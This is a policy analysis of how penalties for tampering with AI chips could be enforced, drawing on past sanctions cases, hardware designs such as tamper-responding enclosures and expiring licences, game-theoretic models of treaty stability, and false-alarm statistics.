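Clinton vetoed the bill on 23 June 1998. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1998), he called the standard unworkably low and warned that the United States would punish innocent firms, including some that did not know who would end up with their goods. He thought the penalties were disproportionate, since a firm that sent a few grams of aluminium powder would face the same sanctions as one that made a major transfer. He also considered the waiver too narrow and argued that the law would harm cooperation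 with Russia, which had begun to tighten its own export controls.

The aftermath partly undercut these arguments. Diamond observes in *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* that each of Russia's new export decrees that year had come shortly before Congress was due to act on the bill. Moscow seems to have responded to the threat of automatic sanctions, even though the president was promising to veto them. To avoid an override of the veto, the administration then announced sanctions on seven Russian firms, and the House postponed its vote. In late July Clinton issued an executive order that gave the government wide discretion over penalties and no longer required proof that a supplier had acted "knowingly". He had objected to a law that would have forced him to punish firms that did not know the end user, but was evidently more comfortable with punishing them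 when he could choose whether to do so.

The low standard of evidence survived in the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, which requires the president to report to Congress every foreign person about whom there is credible information of such transfers. The veto shows why it is hard to decide how strong the evidence for a chip penalty should be. A reluctant official can always say that the evidence falls short of a high standard, but a low standard will punish people who did nothing wrong.

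### Rydell's defence of the Glenn amendment

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, many people in Congress said the tests showed that the law had failed. Rydell thought this standard was absurd, because people commit murder and drive drunk every day and nobody proposes repealing the laws against either. The sanctions had been mandatory for 18 years, and only two countries had triggered them. He also complained that critics demanded proof that sanctions work but asked for no proof that their alternative, "engagement", does.

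Rydell's best evidence of deterrence comes from India. Ramaswamy Venkataraman, a former president, said that India had finished preparing an underground test in 1983, when he was defence minister, and shelved it "because of international pressure", and that the same thing happened in 1995. Rydell adds that nobody can know how many other governments made the same calculation. He argues that even the tests that took place cost India and Pakistan more, because they had to prepare in secret and test quickly. Afterwards neither tested again, and both said they were ready to join the treaty banning nuclear tests.

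Besides deterrence, he saw the law as a way to slow weapons programmes, make them more expensive and show that the United States took its own rules seriously. He quotes an *India Today* article that blamed restrictions on technology for much of the shortfall in India's nuclear power programme. He also argues that American rules have become international ones. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all a country's nuclear facilities before it would supply nuclear goods, and other suppliers later adopted the same condition.

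Rydell answered the complaint that the law was rigid by listing its exceptions. The law allowed a 30-day delay, which Clinton had chosen not to use, and exempted humanitarian aid, food and certain intelligence activities. Congress had quickly added more exceptions, and the Commerce Department had interpreted the export ban so loosely that it reviewed many licences case by case. In his view, flexibility had already been tried in Pakistan in the 1980s and had failed.

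Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about Pakistan. American aid did not lead Pakistan to restrain its nuclear program, and it is hard to see why more discretion would have worked better. The count of two violators in 18 years is weaker evidence, because few countries could test a nuclear weapon in those years and most of those did not want to. Venkataraman spoke of international pressure in general, which in 1995 included direct American diplomacy as well as the threat of sanctions. Neither country had signed the test ban treaty a quarter of a century later.

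The two parts of the defence also conflict. If the law was full of exceptions, Indian leaders could reasonably have expected the sanctions to fade, as they did when Congress allowed the president to waive most of the economic sanctions within six months. Rydell himself wrote that the law might prove too flexible.

Rydell preferred a bill that Glenn introduced in June 1998. It would have let the president enforce a sanction at once, delay it for up to 45 days or, with the approval of Congress, decide not to apply it. Rydell wanted to add a requirement that the president propose an alternative at least as effective as the sanction. A similar approval rule for chips would let a government drop a penalty only by persuading a second body in public, which is harder than signing a waiver but easier than amending a treaty.

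### A fine of zero euros

Euro countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and there were not enough votes among the other finance ministers to advance the procedure against them. The EU responded to this and to the later debt crisis by adopting reverse majority voting in 2011. Once ministers had found that a euro country had failed to take effective action on its deficit, the European Commission would recommend a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of GDP. The recommendation would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers (roughly, a large majority weighted by population) rejected it within ten days.

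Spain and Portugal tested the rule in 2016. In May, the Commission put off its decision until after the Spanish election on 26 June. On 12 July, ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. The fine for Spain could have been about €2 billion. But the regulation allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government. Both governments sent requests, and on 27 July the Commission recommended a fine of zero. The ministers let the recommendation stand in August.

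Reverse voting had worked as written, but it protected the Commission's decision not to punish. A minister who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to overturn that decision. Such a default rule gives power to whoever makes the proposal, so under a chip agreement with a similar rule, the inspectorate that recommends the penalty would become the obvious target for pressure.

Sparing the two countries did no obvious harm, since Portugal's deficit fell below the limit that same year. The EU has imposed smaller fines, as in 2015, when ministers fined Spain almost €19 million under the same regulation because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit figures. In 2024 the EU cut the fine for excessive deficits to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, partly because governments might be more willing to impose a smaller one. This matches Schelling's advice to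 divide a large threat into small ones, but it is not yet clear whether governments will impose the reduced fines.

### Article 16 and Italian oil

The League of Nations had the most sweeping rule. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises automatically committed an act of war against every other member. The others agreed to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately.

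Members soon had second thoughts about Article 16. The United States had not joined the League, so it could keep trading with a country that members were boycotting, and small states feared that boycotting a powerful neighbour would endanger them. In 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, that the Council could recommend a date for joint action, and that members could apply the pressure in stages. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the League criticised its conduct but never found that it had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so no member had to apply Article 16.

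Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. This time the other Council members agreed within four days that Italy had broken the Covenant, and some fifty governments accepted this within about a week. On 18 November they stopped buying Italian goods and banned loans, arms sales and a list of exports that included rubber and tin.

The list did not include oil, which Italy's army could hardly do without. One reason was that American companies could have made up the shortfall. But Mussolini had also let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and Britain and France did not want to fight him and kept postponing the decision. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an embargo would take effect in about three and a half months if the United States held its exports to their normal level. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May, and the League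 ended the sanctions on 15 July.

Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia within a week. If so, fear of Italy's response led the League's members to leave out the one measure that would have worked. Article 16 required them to impose sanctions, but they still chose which goods to include. A chip agreement that required "trade restrictions" after tampering without listing the goods would give its members the same choice.

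### The cases compared

| Case | Did officials make the finding? | Did a penalty follow? | How long did it last? | Who undid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's nuclear programme | In 1979; then waivers and favourable certificates until 1990 | Aid stopped in 1979 and again in 1990 | Nearly three years, then up to eleven for military aid | Congress and the president |
| Chinese M-11 missiles | For technology in 1993; for the heavier category only in 2000 | Light sanctions; the heavier ones waived at once | Just over a year | The president, for Chinese promises |
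| Chinese ring magnets | No | No | – | – |
| Indian and Pakistani tests | Within two days of each | Yes | About six months for many economic sanctions, over three years for the rest | Congress, then the president |
| Spanish and Portuguese deficits | Yes, after a delay | A fine of zero | – | The Commission, with no majority against it |
| Italy's invasion of Ethiopia | Within four days | Yes, but without oil | Eight months | The League's Assembly |

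Officials made a quick finding only when the violator had acted openly. When the facts were disputed, they could delay the finding for years. Even after a quick finding, someone weakened the penalty, usually because of the harm it did at home, a threat from the target or a new need for the target's help. The wording of the law did not keep sanctions in place, but it did change how officials behaved. The clearest case was in May 1998, when a president who disliked automatic sanctions imposed them within two days.

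This comparison is biased against mandatory penalties because it omits states that considered breaking a rule and decided against it. Suppose ten states consider a nuclear test and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The record will show only two tests, followed by sanctions that reversed neither, so the rule will look like a complete failure even though it prevented eight tests. The two states that went ahead will also tend to be those that most wanted the bomb or most expected the sanctions to fade, so their reaction to punishment is a poor guide to how the other eight would have reacted.

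However, the record would look the same if those eight states had never wanted to test. The missing cases are a reason to think that the table understates the success of mandatory penalties, but they do not show by how much. Estimating that would require evidence from inside the governments that held back, which is rare. Venkataraman's account of the shelved Indian tests is one example, and the timing of the Russian export decrees is a weaker one.

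Deterrence cannot explain the missing findings, since American officials took about eight years to reach a conclusion about missiles that had already arrived.

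## Penalties carried out by the chip itself

A penalty built into a chip can take effect without an official finding. A circuit that shuts down when someone opens its enclosure, or when its licence expires, acts within seconds or days, regardless of how anyone judges the evidence. Engineers have proposed three main designs: a chip that disables itself when it senses interference, an operating licence that lapses unless someone renews it, and a shared set of rules that several states can change only together.

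### Chips that disable themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world. If sensors detect interference with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the private key with which it signs statements about itself. Without that key, it can no longer prove to an inspector that it is genuine. The parties can also choose a harsher response, in which the device blows a large number of microscopic fuses and permanently ruins the AI chip.

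Only physical interference triggers the response. The designers keep the sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely, so a supplier could not use them against a customer in a dispute. Nobody can cancel the response either, so a violator gains nothing by threatening anyone. If the response erases a key, the hardware stays intact and the manufacturer could presumably load a new key if the parties allowed it, but if it blows fuses, the damage is permanent.

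The penalty affects only the chips inside the enclosure, which may hold one chip or several. The parties could link the enclosures so that one alarm stopped a whole site, but then a false alarm from one faulty sensor would also stop the whole site.

Tamper-responding hardware usually needs a battery to keep its sensors working while the device is unplugged. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests research into enclosures that don't need one, because the device would compute its key from physical measurements of the enclosure. If someone damaged the enclosure, the measurements would change and the device could no longer compute the key.

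In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee-processor scheme in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect a very high standard of physical security to take several years, and say that early versions might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He put the guarantee-processor scheme on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

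Ansari also argues that tamper evidence, not perfect resistance, is the realistic aim against a government with its own laboratories. But someone then has to look for traces of an attack and decide how to respond, and an automatic penalty was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Licences that run out

A tamper response cannot stop chips that nobody has opened. A remote "off" signal cannot reliably stop them either if they are in an unknown place with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes making the chip depend on a signal that its owner wants to receive. Thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold an allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip is switched on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops the piece of logic it controls,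 and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The circuit generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority to get a licence. The authority signs a licence for that number only, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 such circuits would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100.

An earlier version put the licence check in firmware. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), existing chips could support this within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appeared to have. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a related condition for new chips, which would have to prove their location to work.

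In this design, the penalty takes effect when a chip's licence expires, and whoever holds the signing key can reverse it by issuing a new licence. The authority can refuse licences for 400 chips, for one site or for a state's whole stock of governed chips. How quickly the chips stop depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences run for 90 days and expire evenly over the quarter, a refusal stops about a third of the chips in the first month and the last of them after three. With daily licences, all of them stop within a day.

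Very short licences are risky because a broken connection would have the same effect as a penalty. Petrie recommends licences that last for days at least, to leave time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. The authority would also need backups of its signing keys in several places, because the chips would never run again if it lost every copy.

A lapsing licence is automatic by the test used for other penalties, since the chips stop if every official does nothing. Petrie and colleagues nevertheless call operating licences a "discretionary" mechanism, because the authority can refuse one user and approve another. Whether the penalty is automatic in practice depends on how the authority handles renewals. An office that receives requests from a million chips will use software to sign them. If the software approves every request by default, an official has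 to order it to stop, and may be afraid of the consequences. To keep the penalty automatic, the parties would have to program the software to withhold licences under certain conditions, such as an overdue inspection report, and make that setting hard to override.

Ansari rates remote disablement and hardware licensing as "requires R&D" too. He rates simpler remote checks, which build on security features already sold with commercial chips, as "near-term". He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. Chips installed during those five and a half to eight years would have no licence that could be revoked. Petrie's main case also involves an opponent weaker than a state, namely a well-funded private group. He treats a government that openly tries to unlock its chips as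 the more ambitious case.

### Rules that several states must sign

In the third design, the chip blocks certain computations for everyone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of chips that block training beyond a certain amount of computation unless the model passes safety checks. Attempting a forbidden training run triggers the block. The violator loses that run but keeps the use of its chips, so this is closer to prevention than to punishment.

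States change the rules through firmware updates. In the basic version, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update, and the factory builds their public keys into every guarantee processor. The rules apply equally to all owners of chips with the mechanism, including smuggled chips. No government has to accuse another, which ought to help where fear of escalation is the obstacle. But a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the arrangement by producing chips without the mechanism, although the other states would have time to react.

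A chip can also enforce only rules it can check. The same computation can find a software flaw whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it, and the chip cannot detect which.

This is the least mature of the three designs. Ansari gives "speculative", his lowest rating, to schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Even so, four of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require some authority to approve training runs in advance.

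### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips produce evidence about how their owners use them, and states respond if the evidence is bad or missing, most likely by no longer complying themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules directly. To judge which would last longer, they use a simple game in which two major powers can each keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side discovers a breach, it leaves the agreement too, and both race to build more powerful AI.

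Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side. U(W) is the value of winning the race on the same scale, so U(W) = 2 would mean that a state values winning twice as much as the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or losing control of the AI systems. P(W|D) is the probability that the state that broke the agreement first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as

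U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The left side is what a state can expect from breaking the agreement first, and the right side is what it has by staying in. In the main case, a win is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The first two terms multiply to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A state would have to think it had roughly a three-in-four chance of winning to gain from breaking the agreement.

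The 10 per cent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. The paper assumes that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, and that states that thought it much lower would not be negotiating anyway. The value of 1.5 is more of a guess. The paper says that a win might be worth from 2 to 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. The table applies the formula to several values.

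| Value of winning, U(W) | Threshold for P(W\|D) if the catastrophe risk is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Between equal rivals, detection cannot push P(W|D), the chance of winning after a breach, much below 0.5, because each side still has about a 50% chance in the race even if the breach is discovered immediately. Where the threshold is under 0.5, better inspections cannot keep the agreement from failing. A government that valued winning three times as much as the agreement would comply only if it also thought a race was quite likely to end in disaster.

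The model is probably somewhat too optimistic, as the authors partly acknowledge, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 (an invented figure), the threshold in the main case falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

The only punishment in the model is ending the agreement. Iklé called this kind of response restorative and considered it a poor deterrent, but here it can deter because being without the agreement is dangerous. It also takes little courage to carry out, since the injured state only resumes work it had given up. This works for a breach large enough to justify ending the agreement, but few governments would restart a dangerous race over 400 broken seals, and a violator would know it. The model barely covers such small breaches because a state in it either complies or defects outright.

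### Why Aarne and Petrie favour verification

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement enforced by the chips themselves would probably be less stable than one based on verification, because a state that got around the rules could gain a larger lead. If one side breaks a verification-based agreement and the other notices, the other can use its own chips without limits the same day, so the first side's lead stays small. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could use its chips freely while its rival's chips were still restricted, and the rival might need a long time to remove those restrictions.

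Suppose, with invented figures, that P(W|D) is 0.55 under verification and 0.8 under a ruleset that one side has secretly escaped. In the main case, staying in the agreement is worth 1, while breaking it is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under the ruleset, so breaking it pays off only under the ruleset. The paper's worst case is a software flaw that lets one state free large numbers of its chips from the rules at once. If that state is an approver, it can also refuse to sign any change to the rules that still bind everyone else. According to the paper, even the possibility of this could make a ruleset unacceptable to many important states.

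They allow one exception. A ruleset would be more stable if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules at scale for a short time, perhaps a few hours, because even quick detection would come too late. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible. That judgement could become outdated, because the scenario grows more plausible as AI systems need less time to turn extra computing power into an advantage.

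A weakness of verification is that all the restricted computing power stays ready for use, so if the agreement collapsed, a very fast and dangerous race could follow. In the model, this danger makes the agreement more stable, because a higher P(doom) makes breaking it less attractive. But a mistake or a misread report could also cause the agreement to collapse, and both sides would then face the danger even though it had deterred nobody.

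States also need a reason to join a ruleset. A state that is ahead compares the agreement with its chance of winning from its present lead. With an 80 per cent chance of winning and a win worth 1.5, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. The state that is behind could offer concessions to make joining worth more, but the model does not specify them.

### Refusing to sign

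Rules for AI chips need regular updates, if only to fix errors. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each update expire after a set period, such as three months. The device would then stop until its owner installed the next one. This creates what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one party can demand concessions because the others cannot continue without its consent. If every approver must sign each update and one refuses, everybody's chips stop when the current update expires. An approver that had already freed its own chips from these controls would lose almost nothing by refusing.

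A state facing a penalty for tampering could use the same power to retaliate. China and the United States would surely both be approvers, and either could answer an accusation by refusing to sign the next update. Mineral export bans take weeks or months to hurt and cost the exporter its sales, whereas a refusal to sign would take effect on a date everyone knew in advance.

The first possible remedy is to let a smaller number of approvers, perhaps only one, extend the old rules if the approvers cannot agree on new ones. This keeps the chips running but makes cheating possible. For example, all the approvers might sign a stricter update after an alarming discovery, and one of them might then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that a newer version existed.

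Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but if an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, two can still act together and make demands of the third. Chips could report which version they run, though a state could claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. The paper also suggests keeping each approver's signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions, but leaves the details to further research.

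Their other main remedy is a baseline of permitted computing. A chip whose rules or licence had expired could still do any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, and could still run models that the authorities had approved as safe. Hospitals and banks that only used approved models might hardly notice a dispute between governments. However, nobody could reliably correct the baseline later, because an owner who benefited from a loophole would not install the correction. The authors consider a baseline too difficult for early versions of the technology. They also doubt that a major state would accept even a generous one if it meant giving up frontier AI research indefinitely.

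All these remedies are limited by the number of approvers who must refuse a renewal before the chips stop. If there are n approvers and a renewal needs m signatures, that number is n − m + 1. With five approvers, one refusal stops the chips if all five signatures are required, and three refusals are needed if three signatures are required. If only one signature is required, all five must refuse, including the state accused of tampering. Requiring fewer refusals makes it easier to punish a violator, but it makes it equally easy to stop an innocent state's chips. The parties could bar the accused state from voting on its own licences, but someone would then have to decide which state stood accused, and on what evidence.

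Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. They write that if AI development puts everyone at risk, one could argue that it should proceed only with the consent of all the main parties. They think this would be easiest if research chips could be separated from the chips that run finished products, so that a refusal stopped only the research. Accepting the veto might suit a state that wants development to slow down, but a state that expects to lead has much less reason to agree.

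### Fear before the chips arrive

Having the chip carry out the penalty removes the fear of escalation in some cases, most clearly when a government says that some of its chips have gone missing. The claim may be true, or the chips may be in a secret data centre. Under a licensing system, the authority can stop renewing the licences for those chips without accusing the government of lying, and the government can hardly object to losing chips it says it no longer has. Aarne and Petrie mention this as a way to rebuild confidence after a genuine loss.

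If the accused state openly runs the chips, it knows when the licences expire and who can renew them, so it can threaten those officials both before and after the expiry date. It also has a reason to retaliate, because a single frightened authority could lift the penalty with a signature. If several states had to sign, any one of them could refuse to give in, but the hold-up problem would be worse.

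Much of the fear would come earlier, when governments decide whether to accept the chips. A state that buys hundreds of thousands of them gives the key-holders power over its companies, its research and perhaps parts of its armed forces. That is why Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical. A state can also decline at this stage without starting a confrontation. If it buys older chips, builds its own or stays out of the agreement, there is no automatic penalty to fear.

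China raised this objection before any such agreement existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

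Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for controlling them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that they should not have backdoors or kill switches. He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. The kind of chip agreement that Petrie and his colleagues propose would need Nvidia's cooperation, but Nvidia has publicly rejected the proposal's central idea.

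American law has so far not addressed whether AI chips should have remote-disabling features. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in March that a House committee had just passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, in a version that did not require companies to install them. But Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would raise the question again, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already locate processors, though that is different from disabling them. Even so, a Chinese official who distrusted Nvidia's assurances in 2025 has more reason to distrust them at the end of 2026.

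The dispute also shows how hard it is to prove that a chip has no hidden switch. States would face the same difficulty under an agreement, because each would want proof that the licence system did only what the treaty allowed. Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design, international oversight of production and destructive tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If someone altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them at that rate.

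If rivals still could not trust one design, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave matching results. The authors suggest that this might raise the extra cost of the security features from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Each side could then be confident that the other had not secretly added a way to cheat. But either supplier could also lock the device if its processor had a hidden way to produce a wrong answer.

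States could begin with a less threatening measure, the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe. An owner sets a rule on its own chips for a fixed period, cannot remove it early, and lets others verify that it is there. Two states could make matching commitments and renew them some time before they expired, so that a failure to renew would give warning. Neither could switch off the other's chips. The commitment would prevent certain uses while it lasted, but it would not punish a state that tampered with its chips to escape it.

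## False alarms and disputed evidence

Sensors can trigger a penalty without a decision from a government that fears escalation, but some of their alarms will be false. A false alarm that disables one chip costs the owner the price of that chip, but one that stops shipments to a whole country subjects an innocent state to a penalty that the parties deliberately made hard to lift.

### A hundred false alarms a year

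In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an agreement covers one million governed AI chips. Nobody tampers with any of them, but one chip in 10,000 raises a false tamper alarm each year. That makes 100 false alarms a year, so a rule that punished every alarm would punish somebody about twice a week.

The parties might therefore act only after several alarms at the same site within a year. If the alarms are independent of one another, the number at each site follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With an average of one alarm per site, the chance of at least k alarms at a given site is

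1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2! + … + 1/(k − 1)!).

The chance that a given site reaches five false alarms in a year is about 0.37 per cent. Across the 100 sites the rule covers, the chance that at least one reaches five is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)¹⁰⁰, or about 31 per cent, so an innocent site would set off the penalty roughly once every three years.

| Alarms needed at one site in a year | Chance for a given innocent site | Chance that some innocent site triggers | The same, if false alarms are twice as common |
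|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | over 99.9% | almost certain |
| 5 | 0.37% | 31% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A trigger of eight alarms in a year at one site makes undeserved penalties rare, but it also lets a state open a few chips with little risk of a penalty. If a state opens four chips at a site and each sets off an alarm, it reaches eight only if the site also has at least four false alarms that year, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. Four chips add almost nothing to a country's computing power, but its engineers might learn enough from studying them to open thousands more without setting off an alarm.

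The last column of the table shows how heavily the calculation depends on the assumed rate of false alarms. If the true rate is double what the parties assumed, a trigger of eight penalizes an innocent party about once every nine years instead of about once every thousand years.

A faulty production batch does even more damage, because its alarms are not independent. Suppose 2,000 of the chips at one site have a badly soldered sensor, and one in 200 of these raises a false alarm each year. The site can expect about 11 alarms a year, and has an 84 per cent chance of at least eight. If one state had bought the whole batch, several of its sites might trigger in the same month, which would look like a coordinated campaign.

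### How often sensors and chips go wrong

The rate of one false alarm per 10,000 chips is a guess, and published engineering tests show how hard it would be to measure the real rate. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a sensor that sends radio waves between two antennas inside a computer's case. It raises an alarm if the signal differs too much from a reference recorded when the machine was known to be intact. The sensor misses attacks if the tolerance is too wide, but a tolerance that is too narrow causes "unnecessary system shutdowns or even completely bricked devices".

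In the main test, a robot spent ten days pushing a needle one millimetre thick through holes in the lid of a running server. The researchers set the tolerance so that no normal reading counted as an attack. At that tolerance, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

The lack of false alarms in this test proves little, because the researchers set the tolerance so that there would be none. The test also covered only one server for ten days. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one per 10,000 devices a year, engineers would have to watch about 30,000 devices for a year without a false alarm. The server stayed in an office building, so the test did not cover the heat, damp and knocks that a device is exposed to between the factory and the data centre.

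Avoiding false alarms can mean missing real tampering. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) again set the tolerance so that there were no false alarms. A sensor using a very wide band of radio frequencies, 7 gigahertz, detected a thin needle at all 250 positions tested. But a band that wide may break rules on radio spectrum, and when they limited the sensor to 20 megahertz, it missed the needle at 77 per cent of positions. A programmable reflector inside the case helped, but with randomly chosen settings the sensor still missed between 36 and 70 per cent at the same frequency.

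AI chips also fail without any tampering. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an average of at most 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 processors. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 500 failures a year. These failures are not tamper alarms, but inspectors would have to tell them apart from tampering.

Network faults would be a particular problem for a trigger based on missed location checks. The same work reports that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their network switches fail each month in Alibaba's data centres. A site with 10,000 such links would lose about six a month, so five missed checks in a month would be consistent with ordinary faults. About 0.05 per cent of the switches also crash or develop critical errors each month. Since many machines can depend on one switch, a single crash might disconnect them all at once.

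*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error data from Delta, a large American computing system, to project that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. Technicians would therefore have good reason to open, move and replace governed chips throughout the year, and a host state could plausibly blame a maintenance contractor for 400 broken seals.

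### Punishing firms that everyone knows are innocent

The probability that a trigger is genuine depends on how common tampering is, so a rule that deters more tampering imposes a larger share of its penalties on innocent sites. If a site that tampers always reaches the trigger of five alarms, and one site in 100 tampers each year, about 73 per cent of triggers are genuine. If fear of the penalty then cuts tampering to one site in 1,000, the share falls to about 21 per cent.

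Economists met this problem in the study of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that somebody cheated or only that demand was weak. In the model, the firms cooperate until the price falls below a fixed trigger. They then all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a set number of periods before cooperating again.

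If the price war is long enough, no firm cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and the firms have to go through with them even though each knows that the others did nothing wrong. If they forgave a low price because demand was probably to blame, a firm could cheat and blame demand. They can be sure that nobody cheated only because a low price always starts a price war.

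A simplified two-state version, again with invented numbers, shows why the length matters. Each state gains 1 from every year the agreement is in force and nothing while it is suspended, and values later years as much as this one. The chance of a false trigger is 5 per cent a year if both comply. By cheating, a state gains an extra 2 but raises the chance of a trigger to 55 per cent.

A false trigger occurs after 20 years of compliance on average. If a suspension lasts five years, the agreement is in force for 20 years out of every 25, which makes an average year worth 0.8. A state that cheats adds 50 percentage points to its chance of losing five such years, so it expects to lose 0.5 × 5 × 0.8 = 2, which equals its gain from cheating. A four-year suspension would be too short to deter cheating. A ten-year suspension would be more than long enough, but the agreement would then be out of force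 a third of the time, even if nobody ever broke it.

Better sensors help more than longer punishments. If the chance of a false trigger were 1 per cent and cheating still added 50 points, a suspension of just over four years would be enough, and the agreement would be suspended only 4 per cent of the time.

Later theory complicates the case for mild punishments. A blog post, *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), quotes the economist David Pearce, who worked on the successor to Green and Porter's model. He concluded that punishing mildly on a wide range of signals generally works worse than punishing harshly on only the clearest ones, because a wider trigger distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably. This conflicts with Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into small ones. But the firms in these models can retaliate only by producing more, whereas a great power under a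 harsh and undeserved penalty has several ways to retaliate.

Governments that agree to an automatic penalty should accept, as in the cartel model, that a working rule will impose some undeserved penalties and that excusing each one would encourage cheating. The model also gives them a reason to fix the penalty's length in advance and make it no longer than deterrence requires.

The comparison with a price war fails in other ways. In a price war every firm suffers and none is accused, but a halt to chip shipments singles out one state, which will want to clear its name. The nearest equivalent to a price war would be for all the parties to suspend their limits for a time. That would accuse nobody, but a state that trained a more capable model during the suspension would keep it, whereas firms can return from a price war to roughly where they were. The price-war model also assumes that firms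 know how much demand varies, and nobody yet has comparable knowledge about tamper alarms on AI chips. However, inspectors can examine a suspect chip, while a cartel can observe only the price.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm does not prove that anyone tampered with the chip. A laboratory could often distinguish a drilled hole from a bad solder joint if the chip were intact enough to examine. A chip that destroys itself when its sensors detect interference may destroy some of this evidence.

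An alarm also does not identify who tampered with the chips. A host state evading the rules would probably keep the chips and run them, as would a private operator selling forbidden computing time, and the physical traces would look the same. Smugglers are more likely to remove the chips, while a saboteur has reason to leave broken seals where inspectors will find them. But these are only tendencies, and a government could make its own diversion of chips look like a theft.

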